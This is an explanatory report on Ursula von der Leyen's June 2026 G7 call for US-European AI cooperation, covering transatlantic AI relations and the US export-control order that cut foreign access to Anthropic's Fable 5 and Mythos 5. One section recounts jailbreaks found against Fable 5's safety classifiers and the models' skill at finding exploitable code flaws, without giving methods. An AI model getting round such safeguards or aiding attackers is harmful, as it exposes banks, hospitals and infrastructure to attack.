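# Von der Leyen's proposal for a US-Europe AI alliance at the June 2026 G7 summit in Évian

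## What is the G7, and how had the EU and the US cooperated on AI before?

On 17 June 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called on Europe and the United States to work together on artificial intelligence, especially on testing powerful new models before people use them. She spoke at a lunch for G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies in Évian-les-Bains, a French town on Lake Geneva. Five days earlier, a US government order had led the American company Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone.

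The word "alliance" comes from press coverage. Von der Leyen said the US and Europe "need to be strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News.

### The G7 and the EU's seat in it

The Group of Seven, or G7, consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, near Paris, to discuss the economic slump that followed the oil shock, and Canada joined a year later. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power over its members. The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it (France in 2026) sets the agenda and hosts the summit.

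The G7 leaders set out their agreements in joint statements, which are political promises that no court can enforce. A month before the Évian summit, a White House official said the meeting would seek consensus on future deals but produce no signed ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Governments keep many of these promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how fully members carry out their commitments. Its founder, Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, put compliance with the G7's AI commitments at 74%, with the United States at 76%. For the digital commitments of the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the average was 91% and the US figure 84%. These scores are limited evidence of effort, because some promises can be easy to keep. In their 2025 statement on AI, for instance, the leaders of the G7 (2025) undertook to find ways of supplying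 AI with energy, a commitment that seems hard to break.

The EU is not one of the G7's seven members and does not hold its rotating presidency, but it has taken part in its summits since 1977. It joined because the member states of what was then the European Community had handed their trade policy to Brussels, so the European countries in the group could not negotiate tariffs on their own. The Community's smaller members also did not want the large ones to speak for them. The president of the Commission and the president of the European Council, the body in which the 27 national leaders meet, now represent the EU. António Costa was president of the European Council in June 2026.

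### What a Commission president can promise

The Commission is the EU's executive. It proposes laws, enforces many of them, and speaks for the EU abroad on most subjects outside foreign and defence policy. It cannot pass laws, which need the approval of the European Parliament and the national ministers in the Council. It also cannot conclude a treaty by itself, because the Council has to authorise the negotiations and approve the result, often with Parliament's consent.

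The Commission can need the Council's approval even to sign a non-binding agreement. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland because the Council had not approved it first. The same limit affects cooperation on AI. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries cooperating on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. According to eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a bulletin from a German internet industry association, Washington was pressing the EU to join in spring 2026, but the Commission had no mandate to open formal talks.

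National security is another gap, and probably the largest for this subject. The EU treaties leave it to each member state. The intelligence services and military cyber units that would know most about a dangerous model answer to national governments, such as those of France, Germany and Poland, so von der Leyen cannot offer their help.

Von der Leyen can still offer something useful. The Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, so she can largely decide for herself whether to promise shared testing methods or talks with American counterparts. She can also propose laws and funding. For anything beyond that, she needs the backing of the member states' governments. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa* (2026), two days before the lunch, she announced that the summit's results would feed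 into a European Council meeting at the end of the same week.

### Frontier models and the countries that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse documents and do many other tasks, while older AI systems each did one job. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop being a frontier model within months as better ones appear.

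Very few countries have companies that build advanced AI models. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the technology is concentrated in the United States and China. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. France has Mistral AI, the best-known European developer, but its models are less capable than those of the leading American companies.

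This became a security problem for Europe in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in computer code. A bank or ministry can use such a model to repair its systems, but an attacker can use it to break into them. Payne and Brice reported for Reuters that cybersecurity experts were especially worried about banks. European institutions therefore wanted access to a tool that no European company could supply.

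### The lunch of 17 June

The French hosts gave the session the theme "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) that the session began at 1:55 p.m. and lasted about 110 minutes.

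All seven national leaders came: Emmanuel Macron as host, Donald Trump, Keir Starmer, Friedrich Merz, Giorgia Meloni, Sanae Takaichi and Mark Carney. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) listed them along with Costa and von der Leyen. Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). France had also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the summit, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, took part in the lunch, according to News On AIR's *PM Modi participates in G7 working session* (2026).

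Counts of the business guests differ. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reported 11 chief executives in the room, while the Japanese ministry named 12 companies. Reuters' *Tech executives to attend G7 summit as leaders address AI, online safety* also gave 11 names in an advance list, which it marked as incomplete. The missing company was Italy's Domyn, whose head, Uljan Sharka, appears among the guests in *Sarvam AI's Pratyush Kumar joins AI executive huddle with G7 leaders*, an Indian press report that drew on a White House list. Twelve is the safer figure for the companies, but not all the guests were chief executives. Alexandr Wang, for example, is Meta's chief AI officer.

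| Company | Country | Representative | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Sam Altman | Frontier models, ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | United States | Dario Amodei | Frontier models, Claude |
| Google DeepMind | United States (headquarters in London) | Demis Hassabis | Frontier models, Gemini |
| Meta | United States | Alexandr Wang | Social networks, AI models |
| Salesforce | United States | Marc Benioff | Business software |
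| Mistral AI | France | Arthur Mensch | General-purpose models |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | Robin Rombach | Image generation |
| Domyn | Italy | Uljan Sharka | Models for regulated industries |
| Synthesia | United Kingdom | Victor Riparbelli | AI-made video |
| Cohere | Canada | Aidan Gomez | Models for businesses |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Ren Ito | AI research and models |
| Sarvam AI | India | Pratyush Kumar | Models for Indian languages |

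Every G7 country thus had at least one company present. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, took this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. That seems to be the right reading of the guest list, since a list based on technical grounds alone would have been much shorter.

Business leaders do not normally sit in on a G7 summit. Their formal channel is the Business 7, which gives the leaders recommendations on many subjects. By Kirton's count, Évian was only the second summit at which the leaders held a formal session with company representatives. The first was at Deauville, also in France, in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited the heads of internet companies. At Évian the executives sat among the leaders, with Trump between Altman and Hassabis and Macron between Amodei and Benioff, according to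 Axios' *New global order* (2026). Reporters were not allowed in, so the public knows about the talks only from official summaries, prepared remarks that speakers released, and people who were there.

### Cooperation from 2021 to 2024

The EU and the US had been working together on AI for five years by then, mostly on definitions and methods. Their main forum was the Trade and Technology Council, which von der Leyen and President Joe Biden set up in June 2021. Its ministers and commissioners met six times, from Pittsburgh in September 2021 to Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, and working groups of officials met in between.

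In December 2022 the council produced a joint roadmap on AI, which covered a shared vocabulary, common work on technical standards and measurement tools, and joint tracking of AI risks. The vocabulary came first, in May 2023, with agreed definitions of 65 terms, and was revised in 2024. Shared definitions matter because two regulators cannot compare test results if they mean different things by "robustness" or "bias". The roadmap did not oblige either side to test anything or to accept the other's tests.

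The EU and the US also cooperated through the G7. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, G7 members and the EU negotiated the Hiroshima AI Process, and that October they published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under its eleven points, developers should test their models before and after release, using both their own and outside testers, report serious incidents, protect models against theft and help users recognise AI-made content. Since February 2025, companies have been able to file public reports on how they apply the code with the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries.

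The contacts between testing bodies were the closest precedent for what von der Leyen later proposed. The US government created an AI Safety Institute after a summit at Bletchley Park, in England, in November 2023, and the Commission opened its AI Office in early 2024. At Leuven, the EU and the US announced a dialogue between the two bodies on tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, and their directors held a first technical session in July 2024. Both bodies joined a new international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, months before a new US administration took office.

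Coordination between the EU and the US on AI was already limited under Biden when security was at stake, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026). Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China the machines that print the most advanced chips. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which sorted the world into three tiers for access to American AI chips. Several EU members were in the top tier, but Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania were not and faced stricter licensing, even though chips and computing services are supposed to move freely within the EU's single market. Calcara and Meyers call this probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, saying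 it harmed American industry.

So well before June 2026, the US had already decided without Europe who could have advanced AI. That decision, made in 2025, was about chips.

### The cooling from 2025

The new administration disliked both the subject and the forum. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. That June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a mission that put American innovation first. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* recounts both episodes but argues that they were not a full retreat, because CAISI still had orders to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks and the United States stayed in the international network, which dropped "safety" from its name.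 The paper advises Europeans to talk to Washington about catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and children instead of "AI safety".

The larger dispute was over two EU laws that are not specifically about AI. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act against illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act is meant to stop the largest technology companies from abusing their position. Most of the companies affected are American, and Trump said that such rules were designed to harm or discriminate against American technology. A trade deal in the summer of 2025 set US tariffs at 15% on most European goods but left those on steel and aluminium at 50%, and the US made looser digital rules a condition for lowering the metal tariffs.

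The joint statement of 21 August 2025, which put the deal in writing, touched on AI in two ways. It contained a pledge "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", which each side could interpret as it liked. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act* traces this phrase to friction over those two laws. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its security rules for such technology with those of the US. The EU agreed to this purchase plan under threat of higher tariffs, and Calcara and Meyers count it among the commitments that shape European AI policy from outside.

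Relations did not improve after the signing. Von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations". In December the US National Security Strategy criticised Europe for "regulatory suffocation". According to the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, Washington had by then added travel restrictions on researchers and policymakers to its tariff threats, and the Commission had, for its own reasons, proposed to loosen parts of the AI Act.

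### What still worked in spring 2026

The Trade and Technology Council was defunct. *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, returned from Washington in late April with the impression that the administration did not want a "formal structure" and preferred direct talks on single issues. During that visit, the two sides signed a memorandum and an action plan on one such issue, critical minerals, which shows that they could agree when both wanted the same thing and no European law was an obstacle.

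The EU and the US had agreed to talk about digital policy but had gone no further. On 1 April the Commission announced that it was discussing a "digital dialogue" with Washington and insisted that its laws were not up for negotiation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission and Washington to launch dialogue to strengthen cooperation*. Officials described a forum for clarifying contentious policies and ruled out a joint committee on enforcement cases, according to Crofts and Hirst's *EU says US tech talks will 'clarify' approach not meddle in enforcement* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was in Brussels that day and called the AI Act "a sweeping regulatory framework for an industry Europe does not yet have", according to Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Official to Europe* (2026).

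Helberg also runs Pax Silica. By April its members included Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, but Sweden and Greece were the only EU countries that had joined. Calcara and Meyers could not tell whether Washington had excluded the EU or most EU countries had chosen not to join. They thought a grand agreement on AI was not achievable for now and recommended smaller steps, such as regular policy talks and joint risk assessments.

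Mythos made the matter more urgent, and the Commission dealt directly with the companies. On 11 May its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software flaws. Talks with Anthropic were at an earlier stage after four or five meetings, Sharecast News (2026) reported. Commission officials were due in San Francisco at the end of the month to ask Anthropic to make Mythos available to the EU, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Commission also wanted to "intensify" discussions with the US administration about the most advanced models, according to a Commission official quoted in CNBC's *EU seeks to 'intensify' talks with U.S. on AI models*.

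On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that relied on voluntary testing. The next day, the Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty. Writing on the eve of the summit, Scott expected the French hosts to play down the differences and any language on governing AI to be weak, because the US government had made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that might cause American industry to lose its lead.

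## Why had the US just cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models?

The June order reached Anthropic on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and three days before the Évian summit opened. US officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and wanted Anthropic to fix or withdraw the model immediately, but Anthropic thought the problem was minor. The Commerce Department then used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, and every foreign user lost access.

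### What the models could do

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions on security work, went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) credited Mythos 5 with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so users of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws with it by early June.

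Such a flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the programmers never intended, such as read a hospital's patient records. Defenders and attackers both have to find the flaw first. Defenders then write a patch to correct the code, while attackers write an exploit that uses the flaw to break in. Finding flaws has become faster than repairing them, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching the flaws the models found. Until someone patches a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can find it too.

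Anthropic therefore fitted Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. When they flagged a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers also had to withstand jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak makes a model behave almost as if it had no safeguards, while a narrow one works only in particular circumstances. Anthropic reported at the launch that outsiders it had invited to attack the classifiers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test.

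Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before the public release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. As late as 2 June the company wrote that it had not yet developed strong enough safeguards, and a week later it said that it had. The work may have been nearly finished on 2 June, but the statement looked awkward when a jailbreak turned up within days.

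### Who was using them outside the US

Since April, Anthropic had been giving organisations access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Foreign diplomats complained that the programme was at first open only to American participants, according to *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) by Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary. By mid-April the company was planning to let in British financial institutions, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

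On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that this brought the total to about 200, most of which the company did not name. CPO Magazine lists NATO, Samsung, South Korea's internet security agency and the Korean phone company SK Telecom among those that confirmed they would join, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reported that ENISA would too.

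The launch of Fable 5 on 9 June changed the scale of foreign use, because anyone with an account could now use a Mythos-class model within the limits set by the classifiers. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said afterwards that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it.

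### From the release to the summit

Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the US government before the launch on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

The trouble started at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about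 the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. A source told Reuters that Jassy was not the only technology executive to raise concerns about Anthropic's models that week (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, The Straits Times, 2026).

On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Bracy reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and imposed export controls only when that failed. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had received no earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a security threat. Both accounts could be true, since even hours of tense calls would have given Anthropic very little notice to withdraw a product.

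The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, which was 11:21 p.m. in Brussels. Anthropic disabled both models that night.

The US government feared that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details and that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It added that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, no developer could release a new one. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

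Over the weekend Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. On Sunday 14 June about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. They argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and that the order had taken good tools away from defenders. DW later put the number of signatories at more than 170. Also on Sunday, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's staff were meeting Commerce Department officials as the summit opened on Monday 15 June.

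Anthropic seems to have had the better case on the jailbreak itself. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later found the document behind the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. But Anthropic had spent two months telling governments how dangerous Mythos was. "Eventually a government takes you at your word," the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Since one jailbreak had turned up so soon, officials could also reasonably wonder what else people would find.

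The order may also have had a political motive. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), which supports the view that officials were punishing Anthropic. Against that view, another developer said two weeks after the order that it was limiting the first release of its new models at the government's request. The feud probably made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it is hard to show that it caused the order.

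### What the letter required

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter. Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Breaking the rule could bring criminal penalties.

Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence for a particular product, effective immediately. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress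 that no other agency had reviewed the decision or been required to (S&P Global, 2026).

The letter cited two legal grounds, a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation meant to keep American products away from military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of that regulation odd, because it covers a short list of countries, while the order applied worldwide and required a licence even for a Danish hospital.

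Foreigners living in the United States lost access because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law can treat that as an export to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, so the letter was slightly narrower than the ban on "any foreign national" that Anthropic described. It did apply to Anthropic's own employees on work visas, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include the researchers needed to fix the problem.

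Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to identify them because chatbot users do not have to prove their citizenship. Many people also used the models through other companies' software, which sent requests to Anthropic automatically. Serving an American firm with one German employee could have put Anthropic in breach. With hours to comply and the threat of prosecution, the company switched both models off for everyone and left its less powerful ones running.

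### Whether using a model online counts as an export

Export law was written for things that cross a border, but an online model mostly stays where it is. Its weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, sit on servers the company controls, while someone in Paris sends a question and gets text back. Sending the weights to Paris would be much closer to an ordinary export, but Anthropic was not doing that.

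The Commerce Department had said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the software itself is not handed over, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests its members did not think the department already had that power.

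The government had two possible answers. The first was that a model's replies might themselves count as controlled technology if, for example, they helped someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein thought this arguable, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's classifiers did not work, which was the point in dispute. The second relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If foreigners can copy a model by using it, letting them use it is a little like handing it over. The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one.

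The legal basis was therefore weak but not absurd. Its weakness made no difference on 12 June, because a company facing criminal penalties complies before it disputes the law. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June.

### The "kill switch"

In European debate, "kill switch" meant Washington's ability to cut foreigners off from American technology. Europeans had worried about this since before Fable 5, at first mostly over cloud computing, email and office software. In the best-known case, Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost access to a Microsoft email account in 2025 after Trump imposed sanctions on him, but Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court.

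The June order ended access for every ally in a single night, through one letter to one company, and nobody disputed those main facts. Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* quotes Politico's description of the kill switch as "long seen as a hypothetical threat". Philippe Latombe, a French MP, said the order had proved wrong the people who dismissed that threat. Until then, they could argue that no US government would cut off its allies wholesale, since American companies would lose customers and Washington would lose influence. According to Fortune (2026), the lack of any warning or appeal disturbed European businesses most.

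Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that the label was wrong. According to the published evidence, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. It had no power to recall an AI model as it can recall a drug. Export controls were the strongest tool it could use immediately, and they apply to foreigners because the law defines exports that way. The US drew the same line in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely. Christakis concluded that the cutoff was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost Fable 5 too.

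That is convincing about motive, but it should not have reassured Europeans much, because a bank in Milan that loses a security tool overnight is no better off if Washington was thinking about someone else. Christakis agreed that the dependence was real. He also criticised the use of nationality as a test, since the order covered a French engineer protecting a power grid but not an American criminal. Kerry compared the damage with that of 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of foreigners' internet traffic. President Obama reassured the public then that the surveillance did not apply to US citizens, and people elsewhere concluded that it applied to them.

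Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that the allies were unsettled when they reached Évian. The export controls were still in force when von der Leyen sat down to lunch on 17 June, and foreign users began to regain access to Fable 5 only on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

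## What did von der Leyen propose?

Von der Leyen asked the United States to work with Europe on testing powerful AI models, on spreading the use of AI in industry and healthcare, and on investment. Testing was the only part of her proposal with any detail. She also argued that Europeans should be able to use the best models, which in June 2026 were American.

She made these points in an official statement on 15 June, in her remarks at the lunch on 17 June and in a post on X that afternoon. Press reports often combined the three, although she did not ask the same people for the same things each time.

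### The statement, the lunch and the post

The Commission published the first text, *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa at the G7* (2026), in full. In it, von der Leyen discussed AI after trade, the Middle East and Ukraine. She said that frontier models would drive progress in science but also "multiply the risks", and that the main question was how to introduce new ones safely. She wanted the G7 countries to exchange information and to ensure "cooperation of independent entities that are evaluating models before their market release". She mentioned the United States only once in this passage, when she said that it and Europe were "at par" in adopting AI.

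Two days later she addressed Washington directly. No reporters were in the room, but Payne and Brice and Hürriyet Daily News quote the same two sentences word for word, so her office probably gave out a written text. In the fullest account, from the Greek news site To Manifesto, she wanted the two sides to lead in using AI in healthcare and industry, with their best laboratories working together. She also wanted them to prepare for machines that are "better at almost everything" and to check new models before people use them. This account is a better guide to her ideas than to her exact words, because its English is a rough translation and the report mixes in comments about European computing centres that also appear in UNN's *EU to develop its own AI infrastructure to reduce dependence* (2026), where she is talking about big technology companies.

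Von der Leyen posted on X after the lunch, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. The post was the shortest and plainest of the three texts: "I believe Europe and the US should work together on AI."

The table compares them. For the lunch and the post, it relies on what the press quoted.

| Point | Statement, 15 June | Lunch, 17 June | Post on X, 17 June |
|---|---|---|---|
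| Partner addressed | G7 countries | United States | United States |
| Safety of new models | Independent evaluation before release | Testing, voluntary in the US and backed by law in the EU | Models should be "trustworthy and safe" |
| Wider use of AI | Yes, mainly in manufacturing | Yes, in healthcare and industry | Yes, "from industry to healthcare" |
| Joint investment | No | Yes | Yes |
| European access to the best models | No | Yes | No |
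| 70% of the market | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risks to democracy | No | No | Yes |
| The June order | No | No | No |

Between Monday and Wednesday, von der Leyen narrowed her proposal from seven countries to the United States alone. She did not explain the change. A likely reason is that only Washington could restore access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Trump was present. The US government also disliked multilateral agreements on AI, so a bilateral offer may have seemed easier to accept.

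### Safe and trustworthy models

Safety was the most concrete part of the proposal. In the 15 June statement, von der Leyen said independent evaluators should cooperate by sharing information before a model goes on the market. At the lunch, she compared this with testing aircraft before they fly.

She left open which bodies she meant, which models they would test and what would happen if a model failed. The last question is the hardest, because the two sides have different rules. In the EU, the AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and inform regulators, while the US relied on voluntary testing. According to To Manifesto, von der Leyen acknowledged the difference at the lunch but described the goals as similar. Even with similar goals, a regulator that can fine a company and an agency that depends on the company's goodwill may not be able to respond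 to the same test result in the same way.

### Access as a "mutual interest"

Von der Leyen made the argument about access only in the lunch remarks. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, as Payne and Brice reported. She said it was therefore in both sides' interest that their citizens and companies "can safely use the best AI models".

She did not explain her reasoning, but it presumably rests on the ties between European and American banks, which lend to each other and settle payments through the same networks. If attackers break into a bank in Frankfurt because its staff lacked the best tool for finding software flaws, banks in New York may lose money too. By keeping such a tool from European banks, Washington would leave American banks more exposed to such losses.

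This was probably her best argument, because it appealed to American self-interest. But it justifies only part of the access she asked for. It is a good reason to give strong models to banks, power companies and the people who secure their software, and much less of a reason to give a student in Lisbon access to Fable 5. It also doesn't address the American worry that wider access would give hostile intelligence services more chances to get hold of the models. She may have meant the word "safely" as an answer to that, but she proposed no way of vetting users.

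The EU was still talking to Anthropic about access to Mythos. A Commission spokesman said that EU officials, including some from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would meet the company in San Francisco the day after the lunch, Hürriyet Daily News reported. But while the June order was in force, access would have required a licence from Washington as well as an agreement with Anthropic.

On 15 June von der Leyen had also said that Europe would build its own AI future with "trusted partners", "not in isolation". She meant partners that Europe trusts. The trusted partners scheme that leaders discussed at Évian instead concerned partners the US trusts, and would let chosen countries or companies outside the US use restricted American models. Press reports of her remarks contain no endorsement of that scheme.

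### Wider use and joint investment

All three texts mention both safety and the adoption of AI by businesses and public services. In the 15 June statement, von der Leyen said the G7 countries had to "win the battle of adoption", especially in manufacturing. On 17 June she added healthcare.

She held to her claim that Europe and the United States were level on AI adoption, telling French employers in August that European businesses were adopting AI "at a similar pace to their American competitors", according to The National's *Don't be a spectator* (2026). Company surveys give her some support. The EU's statistics office found that about a fifth of EU companies with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and American surveys have found broadly similar shares, although they ask different questions. But these surveys count a company that uses a chatbot for its newsletters the same as one that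 has rebuilt its factory around AI.

It is less clear what the two governments would do together. A hospital in Lyon can buy software for reading X-rays without any agreement between Brussels and Washington. Cooperation could help if, for example, each side accepted the other's safety approvals for medical AI, so that manufacturers needed only one approval. Von der Leyen did not suggest this or any other measure. One attraction of the offer for the American side was that faster adoption in Europe would mean more customers for American models.

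"Invest together" was vaguer still. She did not say whether she meant governments or companies, how much money, or what it would buy. Previously, she had used investment to mean European investment. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen at the G20 Summit, Session III*, in November 2025, she described the planned AI gigafactories as "large sovereign AI compute infrastructures" that would give researchers, start-ups and hospitals affordable computing power. UNN reported that she defended the same plan at Évian, arguing that promising companies would otherwise leave the EU. An American partner does not fit easily into a plan meant to keep start-ups in Europe. She could also have meant American data centres in Europe or the AI chips that the EU had said in 2025 it intended to buy, but that is guesswork.

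### Her reasons, and the figure of 70%

In the post on X, von der Leyen gave three reasons for Europe and the United States to work together: complementary strengths, shared security interests and a common responsibility to lead. She did not explain them there, but her August speech to French employers helps explain the first. She said Europe "has the industry, it has the researchers, it has the data", as quoted in The National. The United States has the frontier developers and most of the computing power. These strengths make a reasonable case for a partnership, although Europe's are easier to find elsewhere.

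The security interests are less clear. Protecting banks from attacks is one, judging from what she said at lunch, and competition with China is probably another. In the same speech to a French employers' federation, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference* (2026), she listed American strategic protection among the old assumptions of the European economy that had "all disappeared".

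She supported the appeal by saying that Europe and the United States together represent 70% of the market. Reports disagree about which market. To Manifesto wrote "the global market" and ICTbusiness wrote "the world market", while other coverage said it was the market for AI. The Turkish site Haberler also referred to the world market in *AB'den ABD'ye yapay zeka alanında daha yakın işbirliği çağrısı* (2026). That article went online at 3:54 p.m. Évian time, within minutes of the end of the lunch, so the figure was probably in a text that her office had prepared. None of these reports gives a source for it.

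The 70% figure is far too high as a share of the world economy. The Commission itself usually puts the EU and the US together at 43% of world output and almost 30% of world trade.

The market for AI is a better fit. In recent years, market researchers have often put the United States at about half of world spending on AI and Western Europe at about a fifth, which adds up to roughly 70%. These estimates vary widely because analysts disagree about what counts as AI spending. "Western Europe" also includes the United Kingdom, which is not in the EU. Still, von der Leyen was talking about AI, so she probably meant this market.

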